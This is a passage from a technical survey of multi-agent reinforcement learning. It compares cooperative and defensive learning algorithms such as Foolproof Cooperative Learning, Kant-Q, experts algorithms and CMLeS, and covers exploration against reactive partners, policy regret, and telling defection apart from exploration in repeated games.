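The earlier *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced a method that also has a friendly and a defensive mode. In both, the agent learns the value of joint actions from its own rewards. The foe mode is minimax Q-learning. In friend mode, the agent assumes that its partner will help, and values the next state at $\max_{a,b} Q(s',a,b)$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $b$ is the partner's. The agent has a single table, which it can use for only one mode at a time, so, as Jacq and colleagues point out, it is either always friendly or always defensive and can't learn tit-for-tat. Once it has settled on defence against a selfish partner, it stays defensive even if the partner starts cooperating. A Foolproof agent has separate tables for the two modes, so it can switch back without relearning anything.

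The friendly mode isn't cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, where two friend strategies both defect. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) confirmed this in *Kant-Q*, using a version that paid 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. After 300,000 steps, pairs of friend-learners always defected. In a simulated fishery with five friend-learners, a full lake could sustain a catch of 10 tons each, but each asked for about 42 tons and they emptied the lake in the first month. Foolproof agents avoid this mistake because their cooperation table counts everyone's rewards.

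### The experiments

Jacq and colleagues tested the algorithm on four matrix games, four small grid games and one game for three players, averaging each result over 20 runs. A Foolproof agent, or a team of two in the last game, played against one of three partners:

- a selfish Q-learner
- a policy-gradient learner, which directly shifts its action probabilities towards higher reward
- another Foolproof agent

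Three of the grid games came from Munoz de Cote and Littman, and a stage ended when one player reached a reward or after 30 steps. The fourth, Temptation, was new. Reaching a side cell gave a player 20 and the other a penalty of 10, while reaching a bottom cell gave a player 40 and the other a penalty of 20. If both players reached side cells, they got 10 each, and if both reached bottom cells, they got 20 each. Jacq and colleagues compare the side cells to taking a resource immediately and the bottom cells to waiting for winter.

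Neither selfish learner ever scored higher than a Foolproof partner did. In rock-paper-scissors all three averaged 0, and in the other two-player games the selfish learners eventually earned less than the Foolproof partner.

In the three-player game, each player shares, robs or poisons a cake. If nobody robs, the sharers split it. If anyone robs, one robber gets half and everyone else gets nothing. Each poisoner reduces the value of the cake by half and gets nothing. Three sharers earn 1/3 each, and a lone robber facing two sharers earns 1/2. If the other two players poison the cake, a robber gets −1/2 and a sharer gets 0. This gives $V^c = 1/3$, $V^d = 1/2$, $V^r = 0$ and $K = 1$, and a repeated deviator averages only 1/4. The Q-learner learned to share when facing two Foolproof agents and earned 1/3, as a third Foolproof agent would have.

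The payoffs may explain why a simple learner learned to cooperate here. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating even during retaliation, but in the cake game, robbing during retaliation earns less than sharing. Sharing therefore earns more on average once retaliation takes up more than a quarter of the rounds, which even a learner without memory can learn.

These results are weaker evidence than they may appear. The plots show the partner's score but not the Foolproof agent's, so they wouldn't reveal a loss like the −2.5 above. Both selfish learners were standard algorithms that knew nothing about their partner. Jacq and colleagues chose them deliberately, arguing that less naive agents are easier to cooperate with. But a less naive agent may also be better at exploiting its partner, and no partner in the experiments trained against a Foolproof agent to find its weaknesses.

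### The equilibrium proof and its assumptions

Jacq and colleagues prove that Foolproof Cooperative Learning is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. In self-play, all agents explore at the same moments, so none of them mistakes exploration for defection. Exploration never ends, so every joint action recurs in every state and the tables converge to the right values. Once the tables' errors are small compared with the gap between the best plan and the second best, the agents follow the right plan and know the right punishments. From then on they play a version of the folk theorem strategy, and no single player gains by deviating from it.

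The experiments didn't meet the theorem's condition on exploration, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the matrix games, the chance of exploring started at 0.5 and shrank by 10% of its current value each round, which gives only about five exploratory rounds on average, compared with about 200 in the grid games. The tables can still become accurate enough in small games.

Suppose one player runs a different algorithm. If every joint action still recurs, the tables converge as before and retaliation limits the deviator's payoff. The deviator may still gain a little during exploration. In the running example, two players who explore at random average −1.5 in those rounds, while one who always defects in them averages −1. The proof relies on exploration eventually becoming rare enough that the deviator's losses in ordinary rounds outweigh these gains. That argument fails if $K$ leaves an exact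 tie, because the deviator then has no such losses. The conclusion still holds because the effect of exploration on the long-run average vanishes as exploration becomes ever rarer.

A deviator may instead stop taking some action, so that some joint actions never recur. In this case, the proof has the other players cooperate or retaliate only within the part of the game that the deviator still explores. The pseudocode does not include this restriction, and it allows the tables to start with arbitrary values.

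Suppose every entry in the running example starts at 0 and the partner always defects, even in exploratory rounds. The entries for the partner cooperating then stay at 0, so according to the table the partner could earn 0 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer defecting, like a punisher in Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm that fills its table with zeros. Starting the table at the lowest possible payoff would again fix this. The agent could also fix it by using symmetry to infer from its own rewards what the partner would earn by cooperating with a defector.

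The other assumptions limit where the algorithm applies:

- **Visible rewards.** The agent learns what hurts its partner from the partner's own rewards. If it can't see them, it can't fill the retaliation and defection tables as described.
- **Communication.** Foolproof agents have to agree on when to explore. With three or more players, they may also have to coordinate a random punishment.
- **Symmetry.** Without it, rotating roles may leave one player with less than its punishment value, and that player then has nothing to lose by defecting.
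- **A single deviator.** The proof doesn't cover groups that deviate together. Jacq and colleagues suggest treating such a group as one opponent and punishing it for longer, but they don't work this out.
- **Small games.** With five moves each, three players need seven tables of 125 entries for every state. Ten players would need about 205 million entries per state in all.

Neural networks could replace the tables in larger games. Jacq and colleagues saw the retaliation step, which requires solving a linear program to find the harshest mix of actions, as the main obstacle.

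Agents also have to choose the same plan. Whenever taking turns is best, the mirror image of the best joint action has the same total, so at least two plans tie and the gap the proof relies on is zero. Exact copies have the same data and will break the tie the same way, but agents with different starting tables may not. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that two copies aiming at opposite cooperative solutions could each mistake the other for a constant defector and punish it endlessly. In the turn-taking dilemma, each agent might follow a plan in which it is the other's turn to cooperate. Both would then defect, retaliate by defecting, and average −2 instead of 3.5.

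### Related algorithms with other trade-offs

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, built a similar algorithm called learning tit-for-tat. One neural network learns to maximise the two players' total reward, and another learns to minimise the partner's reward. When the agent detects a defection, it punishes for one episode of 20 steps and announces the punishment. A partner running the same algorithm doesn't punish back, which prevents the endless exchange of punishments that the Foolproof pseudocode allows. The agent doesn't know its partner's policy, so it has to judge whether the partner's actions are consistent with those of a cooperative learner.

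Clifton and Riché also built a partner specifically to exploit their agent, which the Foolproof experiments had not done. This exploiter simulated the agent's test for defection and acted selfishly only when it expected to escape detection. They ran it in a noisy version of the running example and in the Coin Game, where each player gains 1 for any coin it picks up and loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. In both games, play against the exploiter converged to cooperation. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter came to expect punishment whenever it defected. The exploiter is a stronger test than a standard learner, although it covers only one way of exploiting the agent.

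An earlier draft, Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a theorem that doesn't require symmetry. The designers agree in advance on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of payoffs. Their agents divide time into blocks, and a defection in one block leads to punishment throughout the next. In each block, the agents first improve their estimates of the right policy and then use it. The share of time they spend learning shrinks towards zero.

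The theorem has demanding conditions. Each agent must be able to verify that its partner's actions come from the cooperative algorithm, and the estimates must improve fast enough. The agreed plan must also give each player more than it could get while its partner punishes it. In an asymmetric game, the plan with the highest total payoff may fail this condition, and the designers would then need a different measure of welfare.

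Kant-Q, which Bharadwaj and colleagues published in November 2026, gives up enforcement to simplify learning. They say that, unlike Foolproof Cooperative Learning, it doesn't need values for joint actions, a shared random seed for exploration, or repeated play. A Kant-Q agent looks for the action that would earn it the most reward if every player chose that action. For each state, it stores one value for each action that all players might take together, and it updates a value only after a step in which they all took the same action. It needs to observe only the state, its own reward, and whether all the actions matched.

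The smaller table allows far larger groups. In the fishery, 200 Kant-Q agents using a shared seed learned to take the sustainable catch of 120 tons each over 12 months. When they explored independently, their actions almost never matched, and the lake collapsed in the first month.

Kant-Q can't take turns in a game with a single state, because it considers only outcomes in which everyone acts alike. In the turn-taking dilemma it would settle on mutual cooperation and earn −1 rather than the 3.5 from taking turns. It also has no defence against defectors. If its partner always defects, the two never cooperate in the same step, so the agent never updates its initial value for cooperation. If that value is high enough, the agent keeps cooperating in the running example and earns −3 in every round.

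## Exploring when the other agent reacts

Foolproof agents explore at agreed times, but an agent that meets a stranger has to explore on its own. The stranger reacts to the moves the agent tries, so the payoffs the agent records depend on the order and length of its trials as well as on the moves.

### Why short trials mislead

Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat in the running example, and the agent picks one of its two actions at random in every round. The partner copies the agent's previous move, so it cooperates half the time whatever the agent does now. When the agent defects, it earns 0 or −2 with equal probability, an average of −1. When it cooperates, it earns −1 or −3, an average of −2. Defecting therefore looks better by 1 point a round, even though an agent that keeps defecting earns −2 a round and one that keeps cooperating earns −1.

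More data doesn't correct the error. The agent loses 2 points one round after each defection, and it attributes that loss to whichever action it is trying in that later round. If it chooses at random, it attributes these losses equally to both actions, so they don't affect its comparison of the two.

Now suppose the agent repeats one action for $n$ rounds and then the other for $n$ rounds. A cooperative trial starts just after a defection, so it earns −3 once and then −1 in each of the other $n-1$ rounds. A defecting trial starts just after a cooperation, so it earns 0 once and then −2. The averages are

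$$\text{cooperating: } -1-\frac{2}{n}, \qquad \text{defecting: } -2+\frac{2}{n}.$$

Cooperation looks better only if $1 > 4/n$, which means trials of more than four rounds. With four rounds, both actions average −1.5. With five, cooperation averages −1.4 and defection averages −1.6.

A slower partner requires longer trials. Suppose the partner retaliates at once but starts cooperating only after the agent has cooperated for $m$ rounds. A cooperative trial then begins with $m$ rounds at a payoff of −3, and by the same calculation it must last more than $2m+2$ rounds. For $m=20$ that is more than 42 rounds, and an agent new to the game doesn't know $m$.

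### Following one strategy for a whole phase

The Strategic Experts Algorithm, which de Farias and Megiddo present in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, deals with this by making the trials longer and longer. The agent has a list of strategies, such as "always cooperate" and "always defect". For each strategy $e$ it keeps an average payoff $M_e$ and a count $N_e$ of the phases in which it has followed that strategy. Phase $i$ works as follows:

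1. With probability $1/i$ the agent picks a strategy at random. Otherwise it picks the one with the highest average.
2. It adds 1 to that strategy's count $N_e$ and follows the strategy for $N_e$ rounds.
3. It works out its average payoff $\tilde R$ over the phase and makes the update
$$M_e \leftarrow M_e + \frac{2}{N_e+1}\left(\tilde R - M_e\right).$$

The factor $2/(N_e+1)$ is the newest phase's share of all the rounds in which the agent has followed the strategy, since $1+2+\dots+N_e = N_e(N_e+1)/2$. So $M_e$ is a plain average over those rounds.

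The agent needs far less information than a Foolproof agent. It has no payoff table and never looks at its partner's rewards. If each of its strategies repeats a single action, it doesn't need to see its partner's moves either.

De Farias and Megiddo prove that, against any partner, the agent in the long run averages at least as much as each strategy earned in the phases when the agent followed it. The agent therefore averages at least the security value if one strategy on the list guarantees it. They also prove that the agent does as well as if it had followed its best strategy from the start, but this requires a "flexible" partner. A partner is flexible if each strategy $e$ has a value $\mu_e$ such that, whatever happened earlier, following $e$ for $s$ rounds gives an average within $c/s^{\tau}$ of $\mu_e$ in expectation, for some constants $c$ and $\tau > 1/4$. Tit-for-tat meets this condition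 in the running example with $c=2$ and $\tau=1$, as the two averages above show.

In *Learning through probing*, Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018) applied a similar idea to partners that are also learning. Before an agent trains on an experience, the partner updates its policy several times in a probing phase. The agent adds up the rewards over those updates, so it credits a move with the change it caused in the partner. Pairs of these Q-learning agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

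### How much to explore, and when

The $1/i$ rule gives the right answer eventually, but it can be extremely slow. Suppose the agent happens to begin by defecting against tit-for-tat. Its average for defecting soon settles just above −2. (The algorithm requires payoffs of at least 0, so the designer adds 3 to each, which changes no comparison.) The agent now cooperates only when it explores, in trials of 1, 2, 3 and then 4 rounds, each of which opens with a −3. After $N$ such trials, the average for cooperating is

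$$-1-\frac{4}{N+1},$$

or −3, −2.33, −2 and −1.8. The agent needs four trials before cooperation looks better. It explores with probability $1/i$ and picks cooperation half of those times, so the expected number of trials reaches four only around phase 4,550, after about 10 million rounds. With a probability of $1/\sqrt{i}$, it gets there around phase 27, after fewer than 300 rounds.

De Farias and Megiddo compare such schedules in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*. The table gives their bounds, up to logarithmic factors, on the number of phases the agent needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of its best strategy.

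| Exploration schedule | Phases needed | If the partner changes later |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ | The agent no longer tests strategies that it has rejected |
| Probability $1/i$ in phase $i$ | Exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ | Tests soon become very rare |
| Probability $1/\sqrt{i}$ in phase $i$ | About $1/\varepsilon^5$ | Tests become rarer, but more slowly |
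| Constant probability | About $1/\varepsilon^5$ | Tests continue at the same rate |

Exploring at the start gives the best bound for a fixed number of phases, but the designer has to choose $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the right stopping point depends on features of the partner that the agent may not be able to observe. If the agent explores at a constant rate, it never does quite as well as its best strategy. The loss can be small, though, because a strategy's phases grow only when the agent follows it, so a rejected strategy gets short trials. For example, if an agent has learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and explores in 10% of its phases, it defects in 5% of all phases, but these make up only about 0.3% of all rounds in the long run.

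The bounds count phases, and $i$ phases can take about $i^2/2$ rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a bound of $1/\varepsilon^5$ phases could therefore mean 5 billion rounds, ignoring constants. Phases of a fixed length $L$ are quicker, but the agent may permanently stay about $c/L^{\tau}$ below its best strategy. For example, ten-round phases are long enough against tit-for-tat but too short to reveal that a partner returns cooperation after 20 rounds.

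A partner can also defect throughout the exploration, planning to play tit-for-tat afterwards. By then the agent has recorded −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so it keeps defecting and both miss out on the benefits of mutual cooperation.

A selfish partner would do the reverse. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat until the agent has cooperated for 1,000 rounds, and then always defects. The agent's average for cooperating starts at −1, and it takes about 1,000 rounds at −3 to lower it to −2, the value of defecting. Over the 2,000 rounds the partner averages −0.5, better than the −1 it would have earned by continuing to play tit-for-tat, while the agent averages −2. The agent is therefore safe but still exploitable. Continued exploration wouldn't have helped, because trial defections against a partner that now always defects would only confirm that defecting earns −2. To stop cooperating sooner,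 the agent would have to give recent rounds more weight.

The partner also doesn't need to change its behaviour to profit. Suppose it always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only 60% of the time. Steady cooperation then earns the agent −1.8 a round and steady defection −2, so a phase-based learner correctly settles on cooperating, and the partner gets −0.6. Adding tit-for-tat to the agent's list doesn't change this, because tit-for-tat ends in mutual defection against this partner and earns only −2. The partner profits from having chosen this way of reacting, because the algorithm finds the best reply to it.

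*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the phase method to infinite lists of strategies, including the list of all computable strategies. Poland and Hutter prove that the average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/10}$ after $t$ rounds, a rate they can improve to nearly $t^{-1/3}$. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the program for the best strategy, and they concede that it is useless in practice even for a 500-bit strategy.

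Poland and Hutter also ran the method in Chicken. It learned to dare against any partner that yields after a fixed number of dares, however large that number. Against AIXI, a theoretical model of a universal learning agent, it ended up yielding because AIXI learned faster. But AIXI failed to learn to dare against a stubborn partner that would eventually have yielded. They therefore doubt that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best against every partner.

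### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

An agent can recover from a bad trial with a flexible partner, whose behavior eventually stops depending on that trial. But a partner playing grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting forever, so an agent that defects to find out whether its partner plays grim trigger or always cooperates risks permanently losing that partner's cooperation.

If the agent assigns probability $g$ to the grim trigger and $1-g$ to unconditional cooperation, defecting gives it an average long-run payoff of $-2g$, compared with $-1$ for never defecting. Defecting is better only if $g < 1/2$. A history of mutual cooperation doesn't help the agent estimate $g$, because both types of partner behave identically until the agent defects.

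An agent that never defects can keep the grim trigger cooperating, but no cautious first move works against every partner. Consider two partners in the running example whose behaviour is permanently fixed by the agent's first move. The first always cooperates afterwards if the agent opened with cooperation, and always defects otherwise. The second does the opposite. An agent that knew which partner it faced could open correctly, defect from then on, and average 0. An agent that opens with cooperation with probability $x$ averages at most $-2(1-x)$ against the first and $-2x$ against the second. These bounds sum to −2, so against at least one of the two partners it averages −1 or less, however well it learns afterwards.

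The odds can be far worse than even. De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent in matching pennies, a game in which each player picks heads or tails and one player wins if the two match. The opponent plays at random for the first $s$ rounds. If the agent's choices in those rounds match a secret string, the opponent then makes the same losing move forever. Otherwise it keeps playing at random. The agent gets only one attempt, and nothing it observes during those rounds helps it guess the string. If it guesses at random, it succeeds with probability $2^{-s}$.

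Some damage can be repaired, but not by an agent that keeps exploring. In an example from Poland and Hutter, a single wrong move sends the agent into a bad state. If it is there at time $t$, it can leave by making the right move $t$ times in a row. Their algorithm almost surely ends up in the bad state for good, because it explores too often to make the right move that many times in a row.

### Policy regret

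External regret can't register any of these losses, because it holds the partner's moves fixed. Policy regret asks instead how much the agent would have earned if it had followed one policy from the start and the partner had reacted to that. Let $f_k$ be the rule by which the partner chooses its policy in episode $k$, given the agent's policies up to and including that episode. Then

$$\text{PR}_K = \max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\pi,\,f_k(\pi,\dots,\pi)} - V^{\pi^k,\,f_k(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^k)}\right).$$

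Against tit-for-tat, the best fixed policy is to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates therefore has no policy regret, while an agent that always defects adds about 1 to its policy regret every round. However, the agent that always defects has lower external regret.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that low policy regret is impossible without strong limits on the partner. They prove three barriers:

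- **Unlimited memory.** For any learner, some partner and game make policy regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes. The partner checks whether the agent opened with the policy that this learner is most likely to choose first, and if so it holds the agent to a low payoff forever. External regret in this construction is zero.
- **A changing rule.** Even a partner that ignores the agent's past can cause regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode, if its policy may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.
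- **Arbitrary reactions.** A partner may have a fixed rule and look only at the agent's current policy, but reward just one secret policy out of all those available. The agent then has to try them one by one. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about $10^{15}$.

They get past the third barrier by assuming that the partner is "consistent", meaning that if two of the agent's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the partner responds to both in the same way there. The agent can then apply what it learns about the partner's reaction in one state to other policies. Against a consistent partner with a fixed rule and bounded memory, their algorithms achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. If the partner remembers $m$ episodes, the agent must know an upper bound on $m$ and change policy rarely, since each change disturbs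 the partner's reaction for several episodes. The algorithms also search through every policy the agent might follow, which is impractical except in tiny games.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested partner, which has no reason to react arbitrarily. But consistency excludes a common form of retaliation. If the agent takes a resource in one part of a grid and the partner responds in the next stage by blocking the agent somewhere else, the partner is inconsistent, because its behaviour in the second place depends on the agent's policy in the first. Foolproof agents punish in this way in any game with several states. Consistency does allow tit-for-tat in a matrix game, which has only one state.

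In June 2026 the same line of work reached games in which the agent sees only part of the state. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, again obtains policy regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, with an algorithm that resembles the phase method:

1. The agent keeps a set of models of the game and the partner that fit its data, and chooses the policy with the highest payoff under any of them.
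2. It follows this policy for $m-1$ warm-up episodes and discards the data, so that the partner's reaction can settle.
3. It continues with the same policy for up to 2 more episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on.
4. It ends the epoch early if the new data contradict the model that made the policy look good.

The last step is essential because without it, the agent could follow one badly chosen policy for a constant share of the episodes. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{K}$ rate, even if the agent sees everything and the partner never reacts.

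The guarantee requires a partner that follows a fixed rule and remembers at most $m$ episodes, though an extension allows a memory that fades geometrically. The agent's observations over a few steps must reveal enough about the state, and its models must include the true game and partner. The partner's behaviour at any point may change only in proportion to the change in the agent's expected behaviour at that point. The partner may react to what it has seen earlier in the episode, but it may not punish the agent at an unrelated point in a later episode.

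### Exploring on a budget

If the agent can't rule out a hostile partner, its designer can still limit how much it loses by exploring. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the agent risks only what it has already won. The rule applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the agent knows the game and a safe strategy, one that guarantees the value of the game. The agent keeps a balance that starts at zero. Whenever its partner makes a mistake, the agent adds its expected gain over the value of the game. It may depart from the safe strategy only if the balance covers the most it could expect to lose by doing so.

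Under this rule, the agent can never take a risk in rock-paper-scissors. Randomising evenly earns 0 on average whatever the partner does, so the balance stays at zero, even against a partner that always plays rock. In larger games, the safe strategy itself is hard to find. Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that such methods have worked in small games with known equilibria, but that the usual ways of computing equilibria don't scale to no-limit Texas hold'em, where strong programs rely on simplified versions of the game.

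The same bookkeeping also protects an agent in the running example, although that game isn't zero-sum. The agent defects by default. Each time the partner cooperates, the agent earns 0, which adds 2 to its balance. Cooperating against a defector earns −3, which is 1 below the security value, so each cooperative move by the partner allows two trials. But two agents that both follow the rule never start cooperating, because their balances stay at zero. A positive starting balance solves this. With 20 points, the agent can discover a partner that starts cooperating only after the agent has cooperated for 20 rounds, and it never falls more than 20 points behind constant defection. An agent in an unknown game has a harder problem, because it doesn't yet know its security value or which action guarantees that value.

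Other methods limit how far the agent trusts its predictions. Damer and Gini designed one for two-player matrix games in which the players' interests may partly coincide. The agent predicts its partner's play and trades off the best response to that prediction against a guaranteed minimum, according to its confidence and a safety margin that reflects how much risk it will tolerate. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, the agent keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the partner's. With high probability, its expected payoff stays above its security value, and it begins to exploit the partner once it has enough observations. The method also covers stochastic games with a finite number of stages.

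### Modelling a partner with a short memory

An agent can avoid long blind trials by working out what its partner reacts to. Suppose the partner's next move depends only on the last $K$ rounds ($K = 1$ for tit-for-tat). If the agent treats those rounds as the state, it faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, and it can learn that defecting now leads to a worse state next round.

The agent doesn't know $K$, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with it. PCM(A), the algorithm that Powers, Shoham and Vu built to meet their criteria, takes a target class of partners as input. Once PCM(A) concludes that its partner is not a copy of itself, it explores until it has seen every history as long as the longest memory in the target class (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010, *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*). With two players, two actions each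 and a longest memory of 10 rounds, it has to see $4^{10}$ histories, about a million, even if the partner plays tit-for-tat, which depends only on the previous round.

Chakraborty and Stone designed CMLeS (Convergence with Model Learning and Safety) to avoid this. It needs only an upper limit $K_{\max}$ on the partner's memory. The agent keeps a separate model for each memory length from 0 to $K_{\max}+1$, which records how often the partner chose each action after each history of that length. In every round it does the following:

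1. It updates all the models.
2. It compares each model with the next longer one and looks for the shortest memory beyond which the predictions stop changing by more than chance would explain.
3. If it finds one, it uses R-max, the optimistic learner described earlier, to learn the best response to a partner with that memory. If not, it plays the strategy that guarantees its security value.

A model without memory can predict only a single rate of cooperation for tit-for-tat, so its prediction is off by at least 0.5 after the agent cooperates, after it defects, or both. Detecting a gap this large requires about 190 visits to each of the four one-round histories, according to the paper's formula with a 1% chance of error in each comparison.

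In the tests, CMLeS played a prisoner's dilemma with two partners that both defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds. With memory length capped at $K_{\max} = 10$, CMLeS identified the true length after about 2,000 steps and played nearly optimally by about 16,000. When the partners acted at random half the time, it took about 30,000 steps. PCM(A) did much worse because it was still exploring the $8^{10}$ (about a billion) histories of ten rounds, while CMLeS needed only the $8^5$ (32,768) histories of five rounds.

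The agent can make an irreversible mistake even when its partner has bounded memory. A partner playing grim trigger needs to remember only the last round, since it can defect forever by defecting whenever it defected the round before. Chakraborty and Stone therefore exclude partners from which the agent can't recover. They also give no guarantee against a partner that knows exactly how CMLeS makes decisions and plans to fool it.

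CMLeS doesn't automatically cooperate with copies of itself either. The published version settles on an equilibrium of the single-round game, so in the running example two copies would defect forever. Chakraborty and Stone say the designer can instead choose an equilibrium of the repeated game, which could be cooperative, but all the agents have to compute the same equilibrium.

### When exploration helps cooperation

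Exploration isn't always just a cost. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied learners that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random. The size of the bonus, $\eta$, sets how much they explore. For an agent with two actions, let $z$ be the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and let $D$ be the current difference between their values. The agent's preference then changes at the rate

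$$\frac{dz}{dt} = D - \eta z .$$

Exploration makes past advantages fade from $z$ over a time of about $1/\eta$ instead of staying there permanently, so an action keeps its lead only if it continues to be worth more.

They applied this to a prisoner's dilemma with two states. In the prosperous state, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 5. Any defection moves both agents to a degraded state, where they earn nothing and have a 5% chance per round of returning. With a discount factor of 0.9, a pair that cooperates has good reason to continue, because defecting gains an agent 1 point but then leaves both agents earning nothing for about 20 rounds on average. But when both agents defect, neither gains by switching alone. If the partner is going to defect, the environment will degrade whatever the agent does, so an agent that cooperates only loses 1 point.

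The amount of exploration determines whether the pair escapes:

- At $\eta = 0.5$, only about half of all starting policies lead to cooperation. The others end in a state where, according to the paper's equations, each agent cooperates about 13% of the time.
- At $\eta = 1.5$, the defecting outcome disappears, and the agents learn to cooperate almost all the time wherever they start.
- At $\eta = 5.5$, exploration drowns out the incentives, and the agents cooperate only about half the time.

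Moderate exploration works because it keeps a defecting pair trying cooperation. When both happen to cooperate, the environment stays prosperous for longer, which raises the value of cooperating again. In a two-state version of matching pennies, where very patient learners otherwise behave chaotically, exploration also stabilized their policies.

The result depends on an environment that itself punishes defection. It also depends on both agents using the same learning rule, estimating values much faster than they change their policies, and giving enough weight to future rewards. Geng and colleagues don't examine a selfish partner, but what it could gain can be worked out from their equations. If the partner always defects, cooperating is worth exactly 1 less than defecting. At $\eta = 1.5$, the agent still cooperates in about 34% of the prosperous rounds, and each time it loses 1 and the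 defector gains 5.

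## Telling defection from exploration and error

A partner that defects may be cheating, exploring or making a mistake, and the move looks the same in each case. An agent that punishes every defection will also punish partners that are only exploring or made a mistake. But if it excuses defections as exploration, a selfish partner can cheat without being punished.

### Exploring on a shared schedule

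Foolproof agents avoid the question by agreeing in advance when to explore. They start the same random number generator from a shared seed, so at step $t$ they all draw the same number $X_t$ between 0 and 1. They explore if

$$X_t < \varepsilon d^{\,t}$$

and never treat a move at such a step as a defection. The initial chance of exploring is $\varepsilon$, and $d$, which is slightly below 1, makes that chance shrink. Jacq and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which would make exploration more common over time.

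On average, the schedule produces about $\varepsilon/(1-d)$ exploratory steps in total, which gives the 5 steps in the matrix games and 200 in the grid games mentioned earlier. Five random rounds of the prisoner's dilemma miss at least one of the four joint actions about 77% of the time, although ordinary play can cover some of the missing ones. The convergence proof requires that exploration never end. Exploring with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ would meet that requirement with only about 14 exploratory rounds in the first million.

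A selfish agent that knows the schedule can cheat safely by cooperating in ordinary rounds and defecting at every exploratory step, while its honest partner picks either action with equal probability. In the running example, the agent gets half a point more per exploratory step than if it explored honestly, and its partner gets one point less. If exploration stayed at 10% of rounds, the agent would gain an average of 0.05 points a round forever, and the algorithm would not be a learning equilibrium. If the probability of exploring in round $t$ is $1/t$, the agent gains only about 7 points in the first million rounds.

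The proof in Jacq and colleagues compares two quantities: what a deviator gains per exploratory round, $g$, and what retaliation costs it per ordinary round, $\ell$. Deviating doesn't pay once the share of exploratory rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

Suppose a partner defects whenever it can and the agent retaliates twice for each defection. The partner then averages −4/3 in ordinary rounds instead of −1, so $\ell = 1/3$, and with $g = 1/2$ the limit is 40%. For the careful cheat above, $\ell$ and the limit are both 0, so the cheat's long-run gain disappears only if exploration becomes ever rarer.

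The schedule doesn't help an honest stranger who lacks the seed, because the stranger's random moves fall in ordinary rounds and provoke retaliation. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that agents that can't communicate would have to estimate whether a deviation comes from exploration or selfishness.

### Counting defections

Suppose the agent knows that an honest partner explores in 10% of rounds and then picks either action at random, so that it defects in 5% of rounds. A cheat defects in 10%. The agent counts defections over a window of $n$ rounds and punishes if there are at least $m$. If the partner defects with probability $p$ in each round, independently of the others, the chance of punishment is

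$$\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

| Rounds in the window | Defections that trigger punishment | Chance of accusing the honest partner | Chance of catching the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 23% | 88% |
| 100 | 9 | 6% | 68% |
| 100 | 11 | 1% | 42% |
| 400 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

With 100 rounds, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A longer window reduces both, but it gives the cheat more time to gain points before the agent acts. In the running example, the cheat gains 1 point and the agent loses 2 from each extra defection, so the agent loses about 10 points to extra defections in 100 rounds and 40 in 400.

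At a threshold of 9, an honest partner also has a 48% chance of being falsely accused at least once in ten windows. If the agent used the grim trigger, cooperation with an honest partner would probably not last much longer than ten windows. A limited punishment can still deter the cheat. Cheating gains 5 points per window over honest play but raises the risk of punishment by about 62 percentage points, so the punishment has to take away more than 8 points, which requires about nine rounds of mutual defection. An honest partner then loses about half a point per window to mistaken punishment.

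A cheat that knows the rule can do better by defecting exactly eight times in every window. The agent never catches it, and it scores 3 points more than an honest explorer. The 400-round test reduces this gain to 2.25 points per 100 rounds.

The agent also needs to know how much honest partners explore. An honest partner that explores in 20% of rounds defects in 10% of them, as often as the cheat, so no threshold on the number of defections can separate the two.

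### Checking whether the partner learns as agreed

Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) compares the partner's moves with those of a cooperative learner rather than counting defections. Their theorem, described earlier, covers agents that can verify each other's learning algorithms, so a harmful exploratory move counts as cooperation if the agreed algorithm produced it.

In the theorem's algorithm, if the partner defects in one block, the agent punishes it throughout the next. The agent then returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

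The blocks grow so that the share of time spent learning can shrink. If block $b$ has $b$ steps for learning a policy and $b^2$ steps for using it, learning takes up 12.5% of the first 10 blocks and 1.5% of the first 100. But the punishments grow too, and a single slip in block 99 triggers one that lasts 10,100 steps.

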